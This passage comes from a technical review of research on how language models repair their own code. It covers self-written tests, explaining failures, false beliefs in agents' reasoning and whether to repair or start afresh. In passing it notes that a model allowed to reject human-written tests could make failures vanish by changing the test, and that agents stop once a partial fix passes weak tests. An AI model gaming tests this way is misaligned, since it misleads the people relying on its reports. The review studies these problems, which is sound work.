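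False alarms do more damage when the model responds by changing correct code. Given full details of the failures, GPT-4o ended up with only 4 fewer correct programs on HumanEval+, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose tests were about as accurate, ended up with 16 fewer. In one case, GPT-4o had correctly written a function that finds the last position at which a list stops increasing. Its own test expected 1 where the right answer was 4, and the model rewrote the function to match. When given only the trace for the same input, it left the function unchanged.

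With self-written tests, feedback that included details of a failure did worse than the verdict alone in eleven of the twelve rows and tied in the other, although the previous section suggested that richer feedback helps. When Chen, Tao and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests instead, details did better than the verdict for all four models on HumanEval+. A wrong expected value in a self-written test is worse than no value because the model tries to make its code produce it.

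Traces did little harm, but the gains were small. Three of the four models improved on HumanEval+ with traces, each by a single problem. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gained more from pass/fail verdicts alone than from traces, so Chen, Tao and colleagues overstate the results when they describe traces as consistently better than judging by final output.

Asking for more tests didn't help either. When GPT-4o wrote twenty tests per problem, the share of error-free test suites on HumanEval fell from 59% to 48%, because the extra tests included more edge cases whose correct outputs are hard to predict.

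### Newer models and whole repositories

*AI-Generated Tests Can Make Coding Agents Worse* (Four Signals, September 2026) summarises a preprint in which weak tests cut repair success on SWE-bench Verified by 3.9 percentage points. The summary doesn't name the preprint, but it is very likely *ExecCritic* (2026), which reports the same figure. The full result is more positive than the headline suggests.

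*ExecCritic* kept the same repair agent, based on Qwen-3.5-35B, and changed only the tests that guided it. Without generated tests, the agent resolved 61.2% of the issues. With Qwen's own tests it resolved 57.3%, and with tests written by GPT-5.6 it resolved 65.3%. The benchmark's own tests raised the rate to 69.4%. The quality of the tests must therefore account for most of the difference.

GPT-5.6 also benefited from its own tests, which raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, about half the gain from the benchmark's tests. This is probably the biggest change since the models that Chen, Tao and colleagues studied. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type where GPT-5.6 had more left to fix, its own tests raised its rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 for the benchmark's tests.

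Other studies of repository repair disagree about whether generated tests help. *ReProAgent* (2026) fed the results of generated reproduction tests (tests meant to trigger the reported bug) back to a model for up to five rounds, and successful repairs increased on both of its benchmarks. *REAgent* (2026) likewise reports that imperfect tests can still improve repair. But in *SWE-Doctor* (2026), a lightweight coding agent resolved 74 issues when it reproduced bugs itself, and 71, 71 and 73 when it used tests from three specialised generators instead. Those differences could easily be chance, but some of the generated tests did mislead the agent because they still failed after a correct repair. Others were valid but covered only part of the issue, and the agent stopped once a partial fix passed them.

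Bug reports usually describe a symptom, which makes such partial tests more likely. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) analysed 7,955 trajectories and found that many agents turned the report's wording directly into a test. These tests captured the symptom but not the underlying fault, and the patches were wrong. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) examined 3,730 checks that agents ran during repair. Of the passing checks that it could compare, nearly half did not distinguish code with the target bug from code without it.

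Omissions also seem to be the bigger problem when agents write a complete test suite. In *TestSuiteBench*, Vechev (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for tests. The benchmark runs these tests on the correct application and on mutants, which are copies that each violate one requirement. On average, 12% of the agents' tests failed on the correct application, but even the best agents' suites missed more than 40% of the mutants. Programs that agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests, which suggests that agents are better at building software than at testing it.

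Chen and Peng (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 rarely created test files but resolved almost as many issues as the best model. When agents did write test files, they included far more statements that print values than assertions that check them. Agents therefore often use their tests to observe the program, much as Chen, Tao and colleagues did with traces.

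### Improving the code and the tests together

Even if neither the code nor the tests are reliable, each can still provide evidence about the other. *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The model sketches several ways to solve a problem and how each might fail, then uses these sketches to choose test inputs. It then writes 16 programs and 16 tests. For each test input, the model works out the answer four times, and the harness keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

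The harness runs every program on every test and counts the passes. If correct programs pass more tests than wrong ones, and correct tests accept more programs than wrong ones, high counts on either side are evidence of correctness. Each round uses the counts in four steps:

1. Replace programs that fail every test.
2. Rewrite the test that the fewest programs pass (but at least one), since it may share a mistake with those programs.
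3. Take the test that the most programs pass, but not all, and repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or every program fails, because they no longer separate good programs from bad.

After at most five rounds, the harness takes the programs that passed the most tests, runs them on new random inputs and picks one from the largest group that gave the same outputs.

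With Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen program was correct on 33.2% of contest problems, compared with 22.1% when the model's ordinary tests picked the best of 16 programs. The average program improved much less, from 19.0% to 23.3% correct, so most of the gain came from better selection. Test accuracy rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. Part of that rise probably comes from the agreement rule, which tends to discard inputs whose answers are hard to work out, including some that would have exposed bugs.

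The method needs a model of middling ability for the task. If the model is too weak, wrong tests dominate and the pass counts stop tracking correctness. If it's very strong, it has little left to improve. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose only from 65.7% to 68.2% overall, although it gained 10.7 points on the hardest benchmark.

The method also can't handle a misreading that all 16 programs share. If one test has the right answer, every program fails it, so the method can't tell it from a wrong test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such a test may be valid, but the fourth step replaces it anyway.

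### Choosing a signal when no tests exist

A model should derive the expected values for its tests from the specification before it sees any code. If it writes tests while looking at its program, it can copy down what the program does, and the tests will then pass whatever the program gets wrong. This precaution isn't sufficient, because the models Chen, Tao and colleagues studied wrote their tests from the description and still made many errors. Ideas about how a solution might fail are useful for choosing inputs, as in CoSPlay, but not for setting expected values. A stronger model can also write the tests for a weaker one, which worked well in ExecCritic.

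For a bug in existing code, the harness should also run each new test on the unrepaired code, because a test that passes there has not reproduced the bug. Even a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards may accept a partial fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore judges agents' tests by whether they accept correct patches and reject wrong ones from many agents.

Requiring a model's answers to agree removes occasional mistakes but can amplify a consistent misreading of the task. Suppose a model works out the right value 70% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. CoSPlay's rule that at least three of four answers must agree then keeps about 65% of the tests, all of them right. Now suppose the model misreads the task 70% of the time, always in the same way, and otherwise answers correctly. The rule then keeps 65% of the tests with the wrong value and only 8% with the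 right one, so about 11% of the kept tests are right, compared with 30% without the rule. Agreement between different models should help if they misread different things, but they may not.

The most cautious option is to ignore expected outputs and repair only crashes. This requires valid test inputs, which models produce more reliably than correct expected outputs. In the experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, 91% to 98% of test inputs were valid, while 77% to 90% of expected outputs were right. A crash on an input that the task rules out is a false alarm, so the harness needs to check that inputs are allowed. Repairing only crashes also leaves wrong answers undetected, and these made up most of the failures that remained after repair in Adnan and Kuhn's experiments.

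When a self-written test fails, the model should be allowed to reject the test as wrong and leave the code alone. Allowing this with tests that people wrote is dangerous, because the model could easily make a failure disappear by changing the test.

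## Finding the cause of a failure

When code fails a correct test, the model still has to work out why. In the four-stage description of the repair loop, this step is the explanation f, which comes before the repair r. A model can find the true cause and still write a faulty fix, or it can misidentify the cause and correctly implement a fix for the wrong problem.

The earlier function, which adds up everything in even positions when it should add only the odd numbers there, returns 54 for `[30, 13, 24, 321]`, where the test expects 0. Suppose that the model concludes that the answer should be 0 whenever a list starts with an even number:

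```python
def solution(lst):
    if lst[0] % 2 == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0)
```

All three visible tests now pass, so the loop stops. But the function returns 0 for `[4, 1, 3]` instead of 3. The model implemented its planned fix correctly, but the fix was based on a wrong diagnosis.

### Explaining the code before repairing it

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model repairs its code better if it first explains what the code does. The method, Self-Debugging, uses a few worked examples in the prompt and no extra training. The model either explains its program line by line or writes out what each line would do on a sample input. The paper calls the second version an execution trace, but the model predicts the trace itself rather than recording it from a real run.

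In one example, the model must find customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". Its first database query returns customers with either kind of order. The model explains the query, notices that the question contains the word "both", and changes OR to AND. The new query returns an empty table because no single order can have both statuses. After explaining that result, the model runs two separate searches and keeps the customers who appear in both. The model had no tests, so it found each mistake by comparing its explanation with the question.

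The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each kind of feedback. On TransCoder, the model translated a C++ program into Python and saw all ten tests. On MBPP, it saw only one of the three tests.

| Benchmark | Model | No repair | Verdict only | Test results | Test results and explanation | Test results and predicted trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
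| TransCoder | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| TransCoder | StarCoder | 70.0 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| MBPP | StarCoder | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

Most of the gain came from the test results, which raised scores by 3.6 to 11.5 points. Adding an explanation changed scores by −0.2 to 2.0 points, and adding a predicted trace changed them by −3.7 to 1.4 points.

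Explanations mattered more for Codex when it had no test results. Its score on MBPP fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it only judged and revised its own code, but rose to 64.4% with an explanation and 66.2% with a predicted trace. GPT-4 rose to about 76% whether or not it explained anything. On Spider, a benchmark of database questions without tests, repair with explanations also helped Codex most, raising its score by 2.8 points and the other three models' scores by 1.1 points or less.

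Explanation mattered much more in the InspectCoder study, where it accounted for most of the improvement over direct repair on BigCodeBench. The Self-Debugging figures include problems solved at the first attempt, but the difference remains when those are excluded. Of the TransCoder problems that GPT-4 first got wrong, it solved about 51% with test results alone and 58% when an explanation was added to them. The value of explaining code therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the tasks and the rest of the prompt.

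Between 60% and 70% of Self-Debugging's successful repairs on TransCoder and MBPP corrected wrong outputs in programs that were already very close to a solution. Some MBPP programs only needed their arguments reordered. In preliminary tests, having the model describe the bug gave no benefit beyond a line-by-line explanation of the code.

### Replacing the model's diagnosis with a better one

A model could repair code poorly because it misdiagnosed the failure or because it couldn't act on a good diagnosis. Olausson and colleagues separated these possibilities by keeping the model that wrote the code and replacing only the explanation of the failure.

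In one experiment, a stronger model explained the failures of a weaker one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote explanations for Code Llama, a model with 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4 wrote them for GPT-3.5. In every pairing and at every budget, the weaker model solved more tasks with the stronger model's explanations than with its own. It also solved more than it did with the same number of fresh attempts, which the weaker models had mostly failed to do on APPS with their own explanations. The weaker models could evidently use a better diagnosis than they could produce. However, a stronger model may also put part of the solution into its explanation, and a budget that counts programs ignores the higher price of the stronger model's text.

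In the second experiment, 16 programmers explained 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, with two assigned to each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The table gives the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Difficulty of the APPS problem | With GPT-4's explanation | With a human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64% | 62.21% |
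| Interview | 19.33% | 45.67% |
| Competition | 3.67% | 14.67% |
| All | 33.30% | 52.60% |

The human explanations differed from GPT-4's mainly in being more accurate. On a quick reading, Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People also said they were unsure in 7 explanations, while GPT-4 never did. Only 2 of the human explanations contained blocks of code or pseudocode, so people didn't get better results by writing the code for the model.

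A rough calculation suggests that the accuracy of the explanations could account for nearly the whole gap. If a wrong explanation never led to a working repair, GPT-4's success rate would be 33.3/0.60, or about 56%, with its own correct explanations and 52.6/0.9125, or about 58%, with correct human ones. This assumption is too strict, because a model can ignore a bad explanation and still fix the bug, but the calculation shows how much confident misdiagnoses can reduce the success rate.

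These models date from 2023, and 40 programs is a small sample. The gap has probably narrowed a lot for short programs, since the models that Daxerer and colleagues tested in 2026 found nearly all the planted faults just by reading the code.

*ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a somewhat newer comparison with human help, though its models are from 2023 and 2024. In most of its experiments, the model o1-mini stood in for a human adviser, either as a "student" relying on its own knowledge or as a "teacher" with access to annotated solutions. On problems published after GPT-4o's training data ended, GPT-4o solved 38.7% alone, 42.0% with the student's advice and 48.8% with the teacher's. But o1-mini solved 59.3% of a nearly identical set by itself, so giving it the problems directly would have worked better. The advice also covered understanding the task, planning and coding, so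 the gains can't be attributed to diagnosis alone. Yang and colleagues also ran sessions with real people on 300 problems, and report that people and models have complementary strengths in finding bugs.

*FeedbackEval* (2025) tests whether a diagnosis is more useful when the model writing it knows the solution. Models repaired 62.9% of programs with feedback from a model that knew the solution, 57.9% with plain test feedback, and 48.8% with feedback from a model that didn't know the solution. A minimal prompt also worked better than this last kind of feedback. This fits Olausson and colleagues' finding about inaccurate explanations, and it means that adding a separate diagnosis step to a repair loop can do harm if the model running it is weak.

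### Whether seeing the failed code helps a small model

A typical repair prompt contains the failed program, some facts from running it and an instruction to try again. If the repair succeeds, it is hard to tell which part helped. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated the effects of these parts in an experiment modelled on a placebo-controlled trial.

The experiment tested three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. İşcan selected 290 task-model pairs in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. For each pair, the model wrote four new programs under each of five conditions, and a pair counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The executed facts were up to six visible tests that the program had failed, with their inputs and outputs. The placebo condition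 replaced these with the same number of generic bullet points.

| What the prompt contained besides the task | Pairs solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Failed code | 8 (2.8%) |
| Failed code and generic bullet points | 11 (3.8%) |
| Executed facts | 15 (5.2%) |
| Failed code and executed facts | 26 (9.0%) |
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 26 (9.0%) |

The model did worse when shown only its failed code than when it started again. Fresh attempts solved 25 pairs that attempts with the failed code didn't, while the reverse happened in 7 (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple comparisons). Adding facts obtained by running the code made up for the loss. Adding generic bullet points helped much less, so a longer or differently formatted prompt doesn't fully explain the recovery.

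But prompts containing the failed code and facts only matched fresh attempts, whose prompts were less than a third as long. Each approach solved 20 pairs that the other missed. This could be chance rather than a sign that they suit different tasks, because two batches of fresh attempts would also differ, as Magnuson and colleagues found when they repeated their runs.

The prompts with failed code also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a different one. To check whether this instruction caused the harm, İşcan ran a sixth condition with the instruction but no code. That condition led to 23 solved pairs, close to the 26 from ordinary fresh attempts. The harm therefore came from the failed code or from the length it added to the prompt, and the experiment can't separate the two. İşcan suggests that a wrong program may anchor the model, so that it keeps writing variations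 on the same idea, but didn't measure this directly.

The evidence that the facts themselves helped is less secure than the main result suggests. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, 3 were solved with the generic bullet points but not with the facts, and 1 was solved with the facts but not with the bullet points. Among the 109 pairs whose best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, 10 more were solved with failed code plus facts than with fresh attempts. When İşcan reran 69 such pairs, the lead over fresh attempts was 6 (p = 0.073), and the lead over the generic bullet points was only 1.

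Large models may behave differently for several reasons, and İşcan limits the conclusions to models of this size. A failed test helps only if the model can connect the wrong value to the line that produced it, which models this small may seldom do. The failed programs were also poor starting points. In 159 of the 290 pairs, even the best earlier program had failed every visible test, whereas a stronger model's mistakes are often closer to a solution. Fresh attempts may also be less useful for large models, as they were in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment on BigCodeBench.

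For a small model running unattended, though, the result is a clear reason to return failed code only with the inputs and outputs that show what is wrong with it.

### False beliefs behind wrong patches

An agent working in a whole repository needs to understand code that it has only partly read. It may follow a sensible procedure and still write a wrong patch because it believes something false about that code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, looked for such false beliefs in the reasoning that models write before each action.

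Four open-weight models, two from the DeepSeek family and two from the Qwen family, each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Of the 400 resulting trajectories, 212 resolved their task. GPT-5.6-Luna extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the models' reasoning, about 191 per trajectory. An agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna then checked each claim against the original repository, the task description and library documentation. The agent could run code, but it didn't see the patch or the test results, so it couldn't judge claims by how the run had ended.

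The checking agent rejected 11.2% of the claims. Two researchers reviewed 896 of the rejections and agreed with 86.3% of them, which lowers the estimated share of false claims to 9.6%. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers didn't look for false claims that the agent had accepted. The table shows the three main types of claim, with error rates before this adjustment. Its last column counts the false claims that the researchers later linked to a defect in a failed patch.

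| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Rejected as false | Linked to a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code or a library behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 69 |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 61 |
| Whether a particular fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 50 |

The remaining 2.3% of claims were about where the existing code fell short of the task, and they accounted for two defects.

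DeepSeek-V3.2 made a false claim about existing code in a task that required it to reject invalid settings. It added a validation method and wrote that the program would call it automatically. The program only did so for top-level sections of the configuration, so the method never ran. In another task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. Its reasoning about whether the tags were case-sensitive ended with "Probably exact". But the software converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

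Only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims named the wrong object or one that didn't exist. More than half named the right function, field or file but were wrong about what it did, and about a quarter applied a true statement to cases where it didn't hold. Looking up names would miss most of these errors, so a checker has to trace or run the code to catch them.

The number of false claims is a weak indicator of whether a patch is wrong. At least one appeared in 96.7% of the successful trajectories. The newer DeepSeek model resolved 64 tasks to the older one's 43, yet it made 60% more false claims, mainly because it reasoned at greater length. Many false claims do no harm because the patch doesn't depend on them or the agent later discovers the mistake. Qwen3.8, for instance, wrongly assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, but corrected this when one of its own checks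 failed.

Two of the researchers wrote a correction for each of the 188 failed patches, then searched the model's reasoning for false claims that could explain the defects. They found at least one such claim for 127 patches (67.6%), and 182 claims in total. Only about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed trajectories was directly linked to a defect.

The researchers then replayed each run to just before submission and sent the agent a message correcting one of these claims. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Only 21 of the corrections resolved the task, often because the patch had other defects. Correcting every linked claim in a run at once resolved 22 of the 188 failures, which would raise the average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%.

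Wang, Huang and colleagues take the replays as confirmation that the false claims caused the defects. The 89% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because correcting a claim also points the agent to the faulty part of the patch. An agent might make the same fix after such a hint even if its written reasoning hadn't caused the mistake. The replays show that these agents can usually act on a correct diagnosis, as GPT-4 often could with human explanations. But people who had already worked out the right patch wrote the corrections, so the replays don't show that an agent could have found the corrections alone.

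Automatic checking could provide some of this help. The checking agent rejected 150 of the 182 linked claims without seeing the patch, but it also rejected many harmless ones. Sending the whole list to the coding agent would make the few that mattered hard to find. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest checking the claims on which the final patch relies, by running the code to see whether it behaves as the coding agent believes. They also recommend looking for guesses that the agent never tested, such as "Probably exact". Saving a tag in capitals and reading it back would have exposed the error in that case.

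Even a perfect check of a model's stated reasoning would miss some failures. In 61 of the 188 failed trajectories, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some of these defects arose during editing. Qwen3.6, for example, wrote part of a patch by hand and put the wrong line count in the patch's header, which cut off the end of a file and broke the build. In another run, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed a function that it had to move to a new file, then deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one.

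## Choosing between another repair and a fresh attempt

When a program fails its tests, the harness can return the failure to the model for another repair, or it can discard the program and ask for a new one. A repair starts from code that may be nearly right and comes with information about what went wrong, while a fresh attempt lacks that information but isn't tied to a bad first idea.

A model that gets several rounds of repair will almost always score higher than it did on its first attempt, simply because it has had more tries. Repair is only worth using if it beats fresh attempts on the same budget. Suppose that a repair succeeds with probability r and costs c_r, while a fresh attempt succeeds with probability s and costs c_s. If those chances stayed the same from one try to the next, the average cost of reaching a working program would be c_r / r by repair and c_s / s by fresh attempts.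 Repair would then be the better choice when

r / c_r > s / c_s

A repair usually costs more than a fresh attempt because its prompt includes the failed code and the error message. If it costs three times as much, it has to be more than three times as likely to succeed to be the better choice. Both chances of success vary by task, and a repair's chance tends to fall after each failed repair.

### The repair tree

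Olausson and colleagues made the equal-budget comparison with a structure they call a repair tree. The task is the root. The model writes n_p first programs, and each program that fails gets n_fr repairs, each with its own explanation of the failure. The tree costs

n_p + n_p × n_fr

programs, and its success rate has to beat pass@k for the same number of fresh attempts.

On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten programs and one repair for each (20 programs in total) than when it made 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and ten repairs for each (22 in total), it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh attempts. These differences are relative, so if fresh attempts solved 60% of the problems, the two repair approaches would solve 63% and about 58%.

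For every model, generating more initial programs improved the result relative to fresh attempts, while adding repairs to each program usually did not help enough to justify the extra computation. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the variety of starting points. If there are only two initial programs and both take a wrong approach, all twenty repairs start far from a solution, whereas ten initial programs probably include one that is close.

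Even in the best settings, repair gave small gains. It beat fresh attempts by at most 8% in relative terms for GPT-4 on APPS, and by at most 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS as a whole, and only with many first programs. Its relative gain reached 34% on competition problems, but few programs of any kind succeed on those. It is hard to predict when repair will win because r and s rise together. If a model can easily repair its code for a task, it could usually also solve the task by starting again.

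### Arimbur's test of newer models

Those models date from 2023. Arimbur repeated the exercise in April 2026 with seven models released in 2024 and 2025, on all 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. In each of up to four repair rounds, each model received the task, its latest program and the error message. The table gives the cumulative percentage of problems solved.

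| Model | HumanEval: first attempt | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | MBPP: first attempt | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
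| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, and the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of each gain. The chance of success dropped quickly. In Arimbur's HumanEval counts, added up for all seven models, the first round repaired 78 of 229 failed programs (34%). The second repaired 14% of those still failing, the third 12%, and the fourth 4 of 114 (about 4%).

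The repair rate also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors (where the code uses an undefined variable or function), 66% of syntax errors and 45% of assertion failures. On MBPP, where the problems are shorter, they repaired about 63% of assertion failures.

Arimbur then compared three repair prompts over two rounds on HumanEval. The minimal prompt gave only the error and asked for corrected code. The second asked the model to explain the bug in one or two sentences first, and the third asked it to reason step by step about the error, its cause and the fix. The table gives the gain in percentage points. Scout has no result for the minimal prompt because the provider's rate limits ended the run early.

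| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

The reasoning prompt worked best for every model, though for the smallest it beat the minimal prompt by only three problems. But the first-attempt prompt told the models to return code without explanations, so some of the gain may come from letting them reason at all. A fresh attempt that also allowed reasoning might have done better too.

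### Repair against five fresh samples

For four of the models, Arimbur also compared the whole repair loop with five fresh attempts on HumanEval.

| Model | Solved by repair | Tokens | Solved by five fresh attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
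| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than fresh attempts and becomes more competitive as models get stronger. The comparison doesn't support the claim about tokens, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-attempt method generated five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed.

The published counts allow a rough correction. Llama 3.3 70B made 820 fresh calls, at about 280 tokens each. It failed 28 problems on its first attempt in the repair experiment. If it had failed about as many here and had stopped at the first success on each problem, it would have needed at most 276 calls, or about 78,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 that repair used. By the same estimate, fresh attempts would also use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models. The estimate also implies that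 each repair call used a little over three times as many tokens as a fresh call. Most of the extra tokens are probably in the prompt, which providers usually charge less for, so the difference in price would be smaller.

The success rates are also uncertain. Repair ran at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the likeliest next token, and the fresh attempts ran at 0.8, which adds randomness. Arimbur notes that this mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of temperature. Repair solved four more problems than fresh attempts for Llama 3.3 70B, but that model's repair results differed by five problems between two experiments with the same minimal prompt. After two rounds, it had solved 90.9% of the problems in the main experiment and 87.8% in the prompt comparison. On this evidence, repair and fresh attempts performed about equally well.

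Some of the gains over the first attempt may not come from debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 73.2% on its first attempt at HumanEval, partly because the software that extracts code from its replies sometimes failed when they included reasoning. A second try can fix that without any change to the program's logic. In a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0% to 16%, and Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the required input and output format. The other three models in that trial rose by 2 to 8 points, or one to four problems.

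HumanEval and MBPP are also easy for current models, and scoring both methods on the tests that guided the repairs probably favours repair.

### Contest problems with private tests

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) used harder problems, mainly from CodeContests, a programming-contest benchmark. The models repaired their code using the public tests, and the researchers judged the final program on all tests, including private ones.

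Their measure, pass n@k, suits unattended use better than pass@k. The model generates k programs, the harness picks n of them by their results on the public tests, and the task counts as solved if at least one of those n is correct. The table shows pass 1@3, so each method generated three programs and submitted one.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 27.6% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
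| Fresh attempts with reasoning prompts | 29.0% | 28.9% | 31.8% |
| Repair | 23.1% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| Repair with reasoning prompts | 31.5% | 31.5% | 40.1% |

Plain repair hurt GPT-4o and helped the two Llama models slightly. The temperature was only 0.2, which makes fresh attempts resemble one another. At 1.0, Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.1% with either method. Repair was best when the model also reasoned. For the Llama 3.1 models, the most effective version asked for reasoning only after the first attempt failed. This agrees with Arimbur's prompt comparison, and here the fresh attempts had reasoning prompts too. Even with reasoning, repair did worse than fresh attempts for the smallest model. At temperature 1.0, Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.9% by repair and 8.0% by fresh attempts, both with reasoning.

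When it could generate 100 programs and submit ten, Llama 3.1 70B did best with at most two repairs per first attempt. After that, a fresh attempt was a better use of the calls than another repair.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how similar each program was to the one before it, and found that models changed their code less when the feedback was more detailed. Small edits suit a simple bug, but contest failures often call for a different algorithm. Most models did best with simple feedback, either the verdict alone or the failed tests with their expected and actual values. More detail doesn't always lead to smaller edits, though. Adnan and Kuhn's traces led to larger edits than ordinary error messages did.

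### The Debugging Decay Index

If later repairs succeed less often, a harness could restart the model at a fixed point. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a way to choose that point for each model. They fit an exponential curve to the contribution of each attempt:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, t counts the repair attempts after it, and λ is the rate of decay. The contribution has fallen by θ percent when

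t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

The harness rounds this number of attempts up to a whole number and restarts the model at that point, with only the original task in its prompt. Phi-4, for example, has a decay rate (λ) of 0.77. The contribution of its repairs halves after 0.9 attempts and falls by 80% after 2.1, so the restart points for those two thresholds are attempts 1 and 3.

Adnan and Kuhn fitted the decay curve to the results of 17 models on HumanEval. An eighteenth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved every problem within two attempts, which left too little data to fit. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest decay rate (λ), at 1.33. Llama 2 7B had the lowest, at 0.12, but it solved only 11% of the problems in six attempts and the curve fitted its results poorly, so a low λ doesn't mean that a model repairs well.

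The test of the restart rule covered nine models, with six attempts in total each time. The table lists the models from fastest to slowest decay and gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | λ | Restart points (50%, 80%) | No restart | Restart at 50% decay | Restart at 80% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 1, 2 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.97 | 1, 2 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
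| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.95 | 1, 2 | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.93 | 1, 2 | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.77 | 1, 3 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Devstral 24B | 0.64 | 2, 3 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.53 | 2, 4 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.46 | 2, 4 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Codestral 22B | 0.34 | 3, 5 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |

Restarting helped in 16 of the 18 comparisons and raised the average score from 81.2% to about 85% at both restart points. (The paper's text mentions six models, all of which improved, but its table lists these nine, two of which did slightly worse with the earlier restart.) These results are decent evidence that a loop shouldn't use all six attempts on one program.

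The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. No group of runs used fresh attempts alone, so the experiment can't show whether the timing mattered or whether any restart would have worked as well. The earlier restart was better for six of the nine models, which would also be expected if repair added little. Adnan and Kuhn also fitted the curves on the same problems they used to test the rule. Codestral's later restart point left room for at most one fresh call, so its four-problem gain looks at least partly like luck.

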